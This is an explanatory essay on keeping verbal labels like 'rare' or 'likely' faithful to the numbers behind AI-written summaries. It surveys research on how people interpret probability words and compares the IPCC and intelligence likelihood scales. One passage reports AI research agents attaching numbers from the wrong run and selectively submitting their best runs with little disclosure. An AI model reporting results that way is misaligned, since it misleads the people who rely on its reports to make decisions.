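# Keeping verbal summaries faithful to the numbers AI systems report

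## What happens when a number is turned into a word

A verbal summary of a measurement replaces a number with a word. A failure rate becomes "rare", a gap between two test scores becomes "substantial", and a forecast becomes "likely". Doctors, weather forecasters, intelligence analysts and climate scientists have long written this way, and psychologists have studied for more than half a century how people understand these words. AI systems now do the same when they run tests or compute forecasts and describe the results in prose, often for people who never look at the underlying data.

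A *label* is a word or phrase that stands for a quantity in prose. A *label-number mismatch* is a gap between the quantity a label conveys and the quantity it describes. A label is *overstated* when it conveys more than the number and *understated* when it conveys less. For example, "common" is overstated for a fault that occurs once in ten thousand uses.

In a hypothetical example, a company gives an AI coding assistant 600 test tasks and counts a run as a failure if the assistant deletes a file it was told not to delete. The old model fails in 10 of 600 runs and the new one in 5 of 600. A language model then writes a one-line summary for the manager who decides whether to release the new model. The same two counts could give the manager different impressions depending on whether the summary says that failures are "rare", that they have "halved", that the failure rate is "slightly lower",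 or that there is "no clear difference" between the models.

### From measurement to reader

The word is only one place where the manager's impression can go wrong. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) breaks communication down into who communicates what, in what form, to whom and to what effect. It also separates the people who assess a quantity from the people who write about it, since the two may have different aims. Applied to an AI-written summary, this approach gives four steps: a system produces a measurement, someone or something picks which quantity to report, a writer chooses a label, and a reader turns the label back into a rough quantity.

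*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tests language models on a small version of this chain. The researchers simulated the output of a prediction system for events such as floods and drug reactions, and had a language model pick one of seven labels, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". In such a set-up, one system makes the prediction and another puts it into words, so either can fail while the other works perfectly.

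A measurement can be wrong because the script that counts deletions misses files the assistant moved out of reach, or crashes on run 412 and records a pass. A less obvious error is to measure something correctly and then report it as the result of something else. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims in papers that AI research agents had written, comparing each claim with the agents' own files. Among the claims without proper support, about four in five used a value from the files that belonged to the wrong experiment, metric or run. The simplest automatic check, whether the number appears anywhere in the agent's output, accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

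The papers came from a benchmark on which only 21 of 135 submissions passed an integrity audit, so the four-in-five figure is about how numbers go wrong, not how often AI-written papers contain wrong numbers. Still, the coding assistant's summary could easily have the same fault. If the 5 failures came from an easier set of tasks, no choice of word could make the summary accurate.

Choosing which quantity to report is a separate decision, and every option can be true. The writer could report the number of failures, the share of runs that fail, the share that succeed (590 of 600 against 595 of 600), or the ratio or difference between the two failure counts. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, review evidence that such choices influence readers' judgments. People more readily accept a treatment with a 95% survival rate than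 one with a 5% fatality rate, and they generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". A relative change can also mislead a reader who doesn't know the starting level.

A writer can also report runs selectively. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study called InnovationEval, in which agents carried out many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed this in passing or not at all. The agents hadn't invented any of the results, but little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator removed the selection that fell outside the task's scope.

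A writer who has the right number can still describe it with a word that is too strong or too weak, even without meaning to mislead. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons. According to van der Bles and colleagues, the official Butler Review found no deliberate distortion in the dossier, but did find that it had omitted or blurred expressions of uncertainty from the original intelligence assessments, which were expert judgements rather than measurements. A language model could lose a qualifier in much the same way when it condenses a table of results into a paragraph.

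Finally, the manager reads "rare" and forms some idea of how often files will disappear. She may never put a figure on it, but her decision depends on it, because one incident a year calls for a different decision from one a day. People attach quite different quantities to the same word, even one as familiar as "likely". Errors at different steps can also cancel out by luck. An understated label may leave an accurate impression on a reader who habitually inflates such labels, but the next reader may not have the same habit.

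### Kinds of label

Labels differ in what sort of quantity they stand for. Six kinds cover most of what appears in summaries of test results and forecasts.

| Kind of label | Typical words | Quantity behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "likely", "almost certain" | The probability that something is true or will happen |
| Frequency | "rare", "often" | How many times something happens in a given number of cases |
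| Size | "small", "substantial" | How large an amount or a gap is |
| Change | "halved", "slightly lower" | The ratio or difference between an earlier and a later value |
| Severity | "minor", "critical" | How much harm each case does |
| Strength of evidence | "strong support", "no clear difference" | How well the data back a claim |

Likelihood labels have been studied the longest. Psychologists call them probability words or verbal probabilities, and intelligence analysts call them "words of estimative probability". They overlap with frequency labels, but "failures were rare" describes 600 completed runs, while "the assistant is unlikely to fail" predicts how future runs will go, perhaps on tasks unlike those in the test. Severity is independent of both, because five deleted scratch files and five deleted customer databases give the same count.

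"Strength of evidence" causes the most confusion, partly because it has more than one meaning. Some forensic scientists use "strong support" for a likelihood ratio between 1,000 and 10,000, meaning that the evidence is that many times more probable if the suspect is guilty than if the suspect is innocent. Other labels rate the research behind a figure, such as those in GRADE, a medical rating system that runs from "very low quality" to "high quality". Van der Bles and colleagues treat these as different levels of uncertainty, with the forensic label expressing uncertainty about the fact itself and the GRADE label expressing how far one can trust the basis for any claim about it.

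A single sentence often contains several kinds of label. A medical review that van der Bles and colleagues use as an illustration reports a "small, but not statistically significant, improvement" in survival after immunotherapy, based on high-quality evidence. "Small" describes the size of the effect, an estimated 6% reduction in the risk of dying within a fixed period. "Not statistically significant" describes the strength of this result, whose 95% confidence interval runs from a 17% reduction to a 6% increase. "High-quality" describes the studies. A reader who concludes from "high-quality" that the treatment works has mistaken a description of the studies for a description of the result.

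### Wrong numbers, wrong labels and misread labels

The manager might get a false impression of the coding assistant because of a *wrong number*. Suppose the new model failed 15 times, but the writer had a figure of 5 from some other test. "Halved" fits the writer's figures but is false. Tracing the figure back to the run that produced it would reveal the error.

A *wrong label on a right number* is a different fault. The writer has the correct count, 5 failures in 600, but calls failures "frequent". Tracing the figure won't reveal this error, so somebody has to compare the word with the number.

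A *right label that readers misread* passes even that comparison, and only a test on readers would reveal the problem. Suppose the company's style guide defines "rare" as fewer than 1 run in 100. The writer applies the definition correctly, but the manager, who has never seen the guide, pictures one run in a million.

In the best-known real case, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified processed meat as "Carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, the same category as cigarettes. The category reflects how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes. The label was correct by IARC's rules, but many readers thought it described the size of the risk. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues attribute the widespread alarm that followed largely to the failure to make this distinction clear.

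Genetic testing has a similar problem. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics proposed the term "likely pathogenic" for a gene variant that is more than 90% certain to be disease-causing. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that a patient cannot learn from the phrase how probable or how severe any illness would be.

Telling a wrong label from a misread one requires a standard for what the label means. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a table that assigns each label a numerical range. In that table, "likely" means a probability of 66–100%, so someone who reads an IPCC "likely" as 40% has misread it. Most summaries of AI evaluations have no such table. If a summary calls 5 in 600 "rare" and nearly everyone takes the word to mean something far from that, it makes little sense to say they misread it.

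Choosing a word for a number is separate from a model's confidence in its own answers. The model that summarises the coding test can be certain that the count is 5 and still choose a bad word for it. When a model names the capital of a country and adds that it is "fairly sure", researchers can ask whether it is right as often as that phrase implies. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) distinguishes this question from how models interpret probability words.

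Questions about a model's confidence are easy to mix up with questions about the labels chosen for numbers, because they share vocabulary. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues use "calibration" for how well a chosen label reflects a known number, adapting a term for how well the assertiveness of a model's language matches its internal certainty. Grammar sometimes helps to tell the two apart. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, note that people tend to express their own certainty in the first person ("I am X% certain") and chances in the outside world in the third ("there is an X% chance"). The two kinds of question can also arise one after the other. If one model reports 80% confidence in an answer and another turns this into "likely", we can ask whether the first model's 80% was justified and then whether "likely" is a good word for 80%.

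### Why use words at all

Writers could avoid most of this trouble by printing the number, but they often don't. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) cites a study of US National Weather Service tweets in which 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words.

*Verbal versus numerical probabilities* (Erev and Cohen, 1990) describes a "preference paradox" in which people tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them in numbers. Juanchich and Sirota review the evidence in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* Erev and Cohen had four basketball experts make predictions about games. Three used words for 25 of 26 predictions, and the fourth used numbers for 25 of 26. Lay people, of whom there were 21, gave 67% of their forecasts in words. In a 1993 survey by Wallsten and colleagues, 45% of participants said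 they usually prefer words when giving an opinion, and 70% said they would rather receive numbers.

So the paradox holds on average but is weaker than its name suggests, because 45% is less than half. Not all readers want numbers, either. In a study of medical patients that Juanchich and Sirota cite, 35% preferred words, 32% preferred numbers, 22% had no preference and 8% wanted both.

Many studies also measured the preference by offering a choice between a vague word and an exact percentage, which confuses a preference for words with a preference for vagueness. When Du and colleagues made both options vague, for instance "possible" against "a likelihood of 30%–40%", most people chose the numerical range. In Juanchich and Sirota's experiments, participants used words more often overall, especially when they lacked knowledge or were guessing what a person would do, but used numbers for dice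 and cards. That difference shrank greatly once the experimenters held precision constant. People therefore seem to prefer words partly because they want to be vague when their own knowledge is vague. That reason applies better to a doctor guessing at a prognosis than to a program that has counted 5 failures in 600 runs.

Other reasons for using words have less to do with what the writer knows. Mandel and Irwin mention that words are easier to produce, that writers believe their readers can't handle numbers, and that a vague forecast is harder to check afterwards. Dhami and Mandel think the belief about readers is mistaken, since people with weak number skills can also benefit from numerical probabilities. The basketball study offers little support for the suspicion that forecasters use words to escape blame, since the experts didn't use words more often when their listeners had money at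 stake.

The better argument for words is that a reader may not know what a bare number implies. Schneider and colleagues give the example of the R number in an epidemic, the average number of people each infected person infects. An R of 2 or 0.5 means little to someone with no experience of its consequences. Likewise, a manager who reads "5 of 600" may not know whether that is good for a coding assistant, and a well-chosen phrase can tell her.

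A phrase can also imply advice, whether or not the writer meant to give any. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, had participants imagine a financial adviser commenting on a stock. In their second experiment, with 601 people, the adviser described a substantial rise as "unlikely" in some conditions and as having "about a 25% chance" in others. Participants found that words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than the probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than a recommendation. Collins and Mandel favour the explanation that "unlikely" draws attention to the rise not happening, and so sounds like advice against buying, while "a 25% chance" draws some attention to the possibility that it will.

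This affected how people judged the adviser. An adviser who had called a rise "unlikely" lost more credibility than one who had given the number if the stock rose, and gained more if it fell. Collins and Mandel suggest that experts give forecasts as numbers and advice as reasoned arguments, and keep the two separate. For the coding assistant, "halved" on its own sounds like a reason to release and "no clear difference" like a reason to keep testing, so the summary would give the two counts on one line and argue openly for or against release on another.

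## How readers turn probability words into numbers

A writer who calls an event "unlikely" leaves readers to supply the number, and rarely learns which number they chose. Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, describes an exception in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951 the board approved an estimate that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

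Kent then asked the other board members what odds they'd had in mind when they agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. This troubled him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department, since the board members had worked on the text together. It's unclear from the story whether they understood the phrase differently or disagreed about Yugoslavia. Either way, they had agreed on a phrase without noticing that they had different odds in mind.

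Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, tried to attach odds to words. They first picked eleven phrases and gave each a number, but dropped this version because the evidence behind most estimates couldn't support such fine distinctions and readers wouldn't notice them. For the second version, they started with the numbers and allowed only five levels between certainty and impossibility.

| Probability | Give or take | Kent's phrase | Some synonyms he accepted |
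|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | Certainty | – |
| 93% | about 6 points | Almost certain | "highly likely", "virtually certain" |
| 75% | about 12 points | Probable | "likely", "we believe" |
| 50% | about 10 points | Chances about even | – |
| 30% | about 10 points | Probably not | "unlikely", "improbable" |
| 7% | about 5 points | Almost certainly not | – |
| 0% | – | Impossibility | – |

The table has no row for "possible". Kent wanted writers to use the word only for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they couldn't estimate. He also wanted them never to modify it, which would have ruled out "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought he was giving language false precision. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary, though intelligence agencies and the IPCC later adopted their own official scales.

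In the next article in the same journal, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark put Kent's question to many more people, asking 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to pick odds for 41 expressions in steps of ten points. He counted a consensus where at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Probably" passed easily, with 90% of the analysts close to 75%. "Serious possibility" failed, with only 49% of analysts near the most common answer and two separate peaks in the responses. Policy officers generally gave lower numbers than analysts, as the State Department had in 1951, but their most common answer for "serious possibility" was higher, at 70% compared with the analysts' 60%.

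### Stable averages, scattered readers

The average interpretation of most probability words varies only modestly from one group of people to another. Mosteller and Youtz (1990) found this in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* by pooling the averages from 20 studies of 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers, and the studies used different questions, instructions and contexts. Mosteller and Youtz also found that modifiers such as "very" move a word roughly half of the remaining distance to 0% or 100%. If "likely" is 70%, "very likely" is about 85%.

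Two recent surveys give similar results. *Perception of Probability Words* (Fagen-Ulmschneider, 2019) surveyed 123 people, most of them undergraduates. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (Kucharski, 2026) describes an online quiz in which people gave each of 19 phrases a number from 0 to 100. *Tidy Tuesday* (Thimons, 2026) tabulates 5,174 respondents' answers to the quiz.

| Phrase | Median, 2019 | Middle 50% of answers, 2019 | Median, 2026 | Middle 80% of answers, 2026 |
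|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–98% | 95% | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 80–95% | 90% | 75–95% |
| Likely | 70% | 65–75% | 75% | 60–85% |
| Probable | 70% | 60–75% | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | – | – | 60% | 25–80% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% | 50% | 50–50% |
| Might happen | – | – | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 10–30% | 20% | 5–30% |
| Improbable | 10% | 5–22.5% | 10% | 1–30% |
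| Highly unlikely | 5% | 5–10% | 5% | 1–20% |

The medians barely differ between the surveys. The gap between 70% and 75% for "likely" probably means little, because people round their answers. In Kucharski's quiz, more than half of all answers were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5. Kent's table matches modern answers well for high-probability words but not for low-probability ones. He treated "unlikely" and "improbable" as synonyms at about 30%, while modern respondents put them at 20% and 10%. Neither sample represents the general public. Thimons notes that Kucharski's respondents were mostly highly educated native English speakers from Britain and the United States, who may meet such words at work more often than other people.

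Even when the median interpretation of a word is stable, some readers are far from it. One in ten of Kucharski's respondents put "unlikely" at 5% or less, and one in ten put it at 30% or more. If a report called a coding assistant "unlikely" to delete a forbidden file in any given run, the first group would expect at most 30 deletions in 600 runs and the second at least 180.

People agree much more on the order of the words than on the numbers they stand for. Kucharski's respondents also saw pairs of phrases and chose the one that conveyed the higher probability. *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an analysis of the data by the AI model Claude Fable 5, ranked the phrases from these choices alone. This ranking matched the order of the medians almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.995). But some neighbouring phrases were interchangeable. In 473 direct comparisons of "likely" with "probable",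 respondents chose "likely" 53% of the time. Changing "probable" to "likely" therefore won't tell most readers that the odds have changed.

### Why "possible" splits readers

Mosteller and Youtz found one clear exception to the stable averages, the word "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) reports that, in their data, participants consistently placed "impossible" at around 3%, but some took "possible" literally, as a word that could cover a wide range of percentages.

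Kent had already described both meanings of "possible". In the literal sense, it rules out only impossibility. In the everyday sense, it is the lowest term in the series "certain, probable, possible" and suggests a chance below 40%, or 30%, or 20%. A single number represents the literal sense poorly. When a respondent to Wark's survey marked a range, Wark recorded the midpoint, so Kent's own range for "possible", 10% to 90%, would have become 50%. The most common answer for "possibly" was also 50%. Some of the respondents who gave that answer may have meant an even chance, and others that they had no idea.

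In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on four decades of research into probability words, Teigen (2025) describes asking a class about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. When the students completed the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win …", about 80% wrote $1,000. They wrote $1,000 again for "In this lottery, it is almost impossible to win …". They took "possible" to mean that the prize existed, and "almost impossible" to describe their chances of getting it.

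Adding an adjective doesn't stop readers from interpreting a probability word differently. "Realistic possibility" had the widest spread of any phrase in Kucharski's quiz, even though British intelligence officially defines it as a 40–50% chance. The Claude analysis found that most people read it as about 60%, while a sizeable minority put it below 30%, perhaps because they took it to mean "only a realistic possibility".

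### A curve instead of a number

Readers may differ over which number a probability word means, and each reader may also accept a range of numbers for the same word. A survey that collects one number from each person can't separate these two kinds of vagueness. To measure the second, psychologists use a *membership function*, a curve that shows how well a word fits each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

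Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, used comparisons to work out curves showing how well a phrase describes each probability. Participants saw a phrase, such as "doubtful", with two spinners divided into coloured sectors whose sizes showed probabilities. They said which spinner the phrase described better, and by how much. The experimenters used many such answers to calculate a curve for each person and phrase. In a more direct method, people rate how well a phrase describes each of a series of probabilities. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, compared a direct method with the pair comparisons to see whether the measured fuzziness depended on the procedure.

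A hypothetical reader's curve for "likely" might start at 0 for a probability of 50%, climb steadily to 1 at 70%, and fall back to 0 at 95%. She thinks 70% is a perfect case of "likely", accepts 85% with some reluctance (0.4 on the curve), and at 95% thinks the writer should have used a stronger word. The curve shows how well the word fits each probability, not how probable it is that the writer had that number in mind, so the area under it need not equal 1.

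A second reader also thinks "likely" fits 70% best, but his curve rises from 0 at 60% and falls back to 0 at 80%. If a survey asked what number "likely" means, both readers would answer "70%". But if a language model describes an 85% forecast as "likely", the first reader finds the word tolerable and the second finds it wrong. A single "true value" for "likely" doesn't show this difference. It also doesn't show how quickly the word stops fitting, which a writer needs to know when choosing between "likely" and "highly likely".

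A curve can still yield a single number when somebody needs one. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, describe two ways to get it. One takes the peak of the curve. The other takes an average of all probabilities, weighted by how well the word fits each:

$$W = \frac{\int_0^1 p\,\mu(p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 \mu(p)\,dp}$$

Here $p$ is a probability and $\mu(p)$ is the height of the curve at $p$. The first reader's curve peaks at 70%, but its average is about 72% because it has a longer tail on the upper side. Wallsten and Budescu also measure the width of a curve, as variance does for a distribution. The square root of that width is about 9 percentage points for the first reader and 4 for the second.

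Real curves tend to be wide, and only a few phrases, such as "tossup", have narrow ones. Most curves rise to a single peak and then fall, while a sizeable minority only rise or only fall. When Wallsten and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest probability a phrase could mean, the median range was about 10 points for "almost certain" and over 50 for "possible".

The shapes also differ between people. In a 1990 experiment by Budescu and Wallsten, 67% of the curves for "unlikely" rose to a single peak and then fell, while 25% fell all the way from zero. A person with the second kind of curve would consider a one-in-a-million event a perfect example of "unlikely", while a person with the first kind would think the word overstates its probability.

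Readers seem to use probability words differently when a forecast concerns an amount rather than an event that either happens or doesn't. Teigen and colleagues showed participants a distribution of possible costs for a highway. The middle band, from 100 to 110 million dollars, had a 16% chance, and 79% of participants called a cost in that band "likely". Few said the same of costs in the upper or lower tail, although each tail also had a 16% chance. Teigen attributes this to people calling an amount likely when it is typical. A model that summarises a cost forecast could therefore call the middle band "likely" and sound right to most readers, even if that band has only a 16% chance.

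### How consistent is one reader?

Measuring a person's curve is worthwhile only if it predicts what that person does on another occasion, and Wallsten and Budescu report several tests in which it did. In one, experimenters used each person's curves to predict, successfully, which of two phrases that person would prefer for a spinner. In another, people had to say quickly which of two probabilities was larger, with each given as a word or a number. A model that used the measured curves predicted their reaction times 70% better than one without them. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, compared different methods of questioning. They asked for the best number for a word, the range of acceptable numbers for a word, and the acceptable words for a number, and the results agreed closely.

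Differences between people are far more visible. In a 1988 experiment by Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten, 20 participants described 11 spinner probabilities in their own words and together used 111 different phrases. This might suggest that each person uses probability phrases consistently but in their own way, so a writer who learned what a reader means by each phrase could communicate with that reader perfectly.

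The same experiment gives a reason to doubt it, because participants described the spinners on several occasions and, in about half of the cases, the probabilities behind a phrase varied more within one person than between people. The participants were choosing phrases rather than interpreting them, so their understanding could be steadier than their usage. But Kucharski's data show some inconsistency in interpretation as well. According to the Claude analysis, when a respondent's own numbers for two phrases differed by more than 40 points, their choice of the higher phrase agreed with those numbers 99% of the time. When the numbers differed by less than 5 points, agreement fell to 73%. Much of that could be ordinary noise, given how coarsely people round, but it suggests that nobody has a precise value in mind for "likely".

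The same person's reading of a word varies much more with context. In one of the 1986 experiments, weather forecasters interpreted "chance" in medical sentences. Their own service allowed the word only for rain probabilities of 30% to 50%. On average, they read it as 39% when it described whether a twisted ankle was sprained, which is common, and as 18% when it described a life-threatening reaction to a flu shot, which is rare. Their expectations about the event had affected their reading of the word. The severity of an outcome may have a similar influence, but severe medical outcomes are usually also rare, so the two effects are hard to separate.

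Readers consistently rank words that are far apart in meaning, and their judgments of a word form a recognisable curve within one context, but they don't give the same word the same number in every context. Wallsten and Budescu also cite two studies in which readers took phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the people who chose them intended. If a writer uses "very likely" to mean 90%, many readers will probably take it to mean less.

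### Negative words

The probabilities people assign to opposite terms such as "likely" and "unlikely" tend to add up to less than 100%. In a 1967 study by Lichtenstein and Newman, which the Dutch article cites, the average was 79% for "quite likely" and 11% for "quite unlikely", a total of 90%. In Kucharski's data, the medians for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 95%, and those for "probable" and "improbable" to 85%. Reagan and colleagues found the same tendency more generally, with positive expressions lying closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, except for phrases built on "chance".

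Mosteller and Youtz's halving rule also applies to negation. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points below 100%, then "unlikely" should mean about half of 30%, or 15%. A writer who uses "unlikely" for 30%, assuming it mirrors "likely" at 70%, will therefore give many readers too low a figure.

There is weaker evidence that people also read negative words less precisely. Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, list the standard deviations of answers in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey: 11.3 points for "likely" and 15.0 for "unlikely", and 8.4 for "highly likely" and 17.3 for "highly unlikely". Wark's analysts agreed slightly less on "probably not" (85%) than on "probably" (90%).

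But the middle half of the answers for "highly unlikely" ran only from 5% to 10%, so a few people must have given very high numbers to produce the large spread. They may have missed the "un-". Kucharski mentions this kind of misreading in the notes to *CAPphrase*, the public version of his data. In his much larger sample, the difference in spread nearly disappears, with standard deviations of 10.3 for "likely" and 11.3 for "unlikely", and 12.0 for "probable" and 11.6 for "improbable". The lopsided totals are therefore a firmer finding than the extra imprecision. Even if readers only occasionally miss the negation, the mistake could matter a great deal, because those who make it come away believing the opposite.

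### Words that point towards or away from an event

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still leave different impressions. "There is a small chance that the assistant will delete a file" makes a reader think about the deletion, while "The assistant is unlikely to delete a file" makes the reader think about the file not being deleted. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, calls this property *directionality*. Positive phrases, such as "possible" and "a chance", direct attention to the event happening, and negative phrases, such as "doubtful" and "not certain", direct attention to it not happening. A phrase can be positive even when the event is bad, as in "a risk of death".

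Teigen and Brun identified a phrase's direction by asking people to complete a sentence with a reason. People mention a tennis player's strength to explain why she has "a chance" of winning, but her opponent's strength to explain why it is "uncertain" that she will win. Most phrases gave clear results, so people agree on the direction of phrases even when they disagree on the probability. Even "a slight possibility" drew more reasons for the event than against it. "A small probability" was more ambiguous, and Teigen suspects, from informal observation only, that "the probability is small" sounds even more negative.

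A phrase's direction can even outweigh its probability in readers' judgements. Teigen invented two forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price did reach $20, and two-thirds of them said the first forecaster had been more right.

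The choice of phrase also affects decisions. Teigen and Brun asked participants whether a patient should try a new migraine treatment. Nearly all advised her to try it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". Yet people took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30–35%. Among participants who received only a number, 58% recommended the treatment. This fits Collins and Mandel's finding that words convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability.

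Speakers also tend to choose positive or negative phrasing according to whether a probability has risen or fallen. Juanchich and colleagues found that people tend to call a probability that has risen from 30% to 60% "probable", and one that has fallen from 90% to 60% "not certain". Readers can therefore learn something about the trend from the phrasing, if there was a trend. If a summariser picks "not certain" for variety, with no earlier estimate to compare against, readers may infer a decline that never happened.

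The negative direction of "unlikely" can do real harm when the word describes a rare but serious event. Kent warned in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, and that calling it "improbable" would probably sound more negative than the writer intended. In his 2025 lecture, Teigen described recent work by Juanchich and colleagues on climate forecasts. They found that people tend to disregard low-probability events when a report calls them "unlikely", the term the IPCC recommends. The researchers advise saying that there is a low probability of the event, which keeps the reader's attention on what could happen.

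## Fixed scales for likelihood words in intelligence and climate reports

Several large organisations give their writers a *scale*, a published table that assigns each label a numerical range, called its *band*. A writer finds the band that contains the probability and uses its label. A reader who knows the scale can work back from the label to the band, but not to the exact number.

The IPCC's current scale comes from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives the scale for their reports in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

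| IPCC label | IPCC band | ICD 203 labels | ICD 203 band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely / probable | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% |
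| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% |

The IPCC's bands are nested, with "very likely" inside "likely" and "virtually certain" inside both. An IPCC author may therefore call a 93% event "likely", though the label understates the probability. Under ICD 203, whose bands are separate, the same label would be a mistake. Nesting helps when authors know a probability is at least 66% but can't tell whether it is 70% or 95%, because they can still use "likely". An analyst using ICD 203 would have to choose between two labels.

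The same label can also stand for different numbers. An event with a probability of 15% is "very unlikely" under ICD 203 but only "unlikely" under the IPCC scale, where "very unlikely" stops at 10%. Some probabilities have a label on one scale but not the other. If the manager from the earlier example treats 5 failures in 600 as the chance that the coding assistant will fail on its next run, that chance is about 0.8%. Three IPCC labels fit it ("unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely"), but no ICD 203 label does, because the lowest band starts at 1%.

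Teigen sets out two more scales, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and NATO. EFSA kept the IPCC's cut-offs but removed the overlap between bands, so its "likely" runs from 66% to 90%. The next table gives the label for the same probability on all four scales. Where more than one of the IPCC's seven standard labels applies, the table uses the narrowest.

| Probability | IPCC | ICD 203 | EFSA | NATO |
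|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Very unlikely | Almost no chance | Extremely unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 42% | About as likely as not | Unlikely | About as likely as not | Even chance |
| 63% | About as likely as not | Likely | About as likely as not | Likely |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely | Likely | Likely |
| 97% | Very likely | Almost certain | Extremely likely | Highly likely |

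An instruction to "use standard likelihood terms" is therefore incomplete, for a person or a language model, unless it names the scale.

### How an IPCC author arrives at "likely"

Looking up the label is the last part of the IPCC's procedure, and many findings never get that far. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask each team of authors to work through these steps:

1. The team rates the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust", according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. It rates the degree of agreement as "low", "medium" or "high".
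2. It combines the two ratings into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for this, but more evidence and more agreement should generally mean more confidence. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports those two ratings and stops.
3. If the team can also estimate a probability, from statistics, models or expert judgement, it may add a likelihood label. For the probability of an event, its confidence should be "high" or "very high", and it then needn't state the confidence level.
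4. It explains its reasoning in the chapter, in what the IPCC calls a "traceable account".

The more authors know, the more precise their wording can be. If they know only the direction of a change, or its order of magnitude, they give a confidence level at most. If they can give a full probability distribution, or a range such as 90–95%, the guidance recommends that over a likelihood label. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they may state the finding as fact.

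The writer of the coding summary might want to claim that the new model will delete fewer files than the old one in customers' projects. One set of 600 test tasks provides little evidence about customers' projects. Under the IPCC's rules, the writer might have to describe the evidence as "limited", however exact the two counts are.

The guidance also bans using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. It suggests that team members write down their own estimates before discussing them. The stated aim is to stop groups from converging too early and becoming overconfident, but this practice would also have shown the members of Kent's board how far apart their odds were.

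EFSA's advice covers even more cases where a likelihood label would not fit. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes eight ways an assessment can express uncertainty. They include an unqualified conclusion, a description of the sources of uncertainty, an inconclusive result, a precise or approximate probability, and a full distribution. The guidance gives separate advice for three audiences, from "entry" level to "technical". Hart and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence was limited, that some of the advice rests on judgement, and that EFSA's own focus groups and survey had weaknesses.

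### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how well founded that judgement is. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with very high confidence. An untested computer model might produce a 95% chance of a flood, but its users might have very little confidence in that figure. If a report used one label for both, readers couldn't tell a well-founded 50% from a guess.

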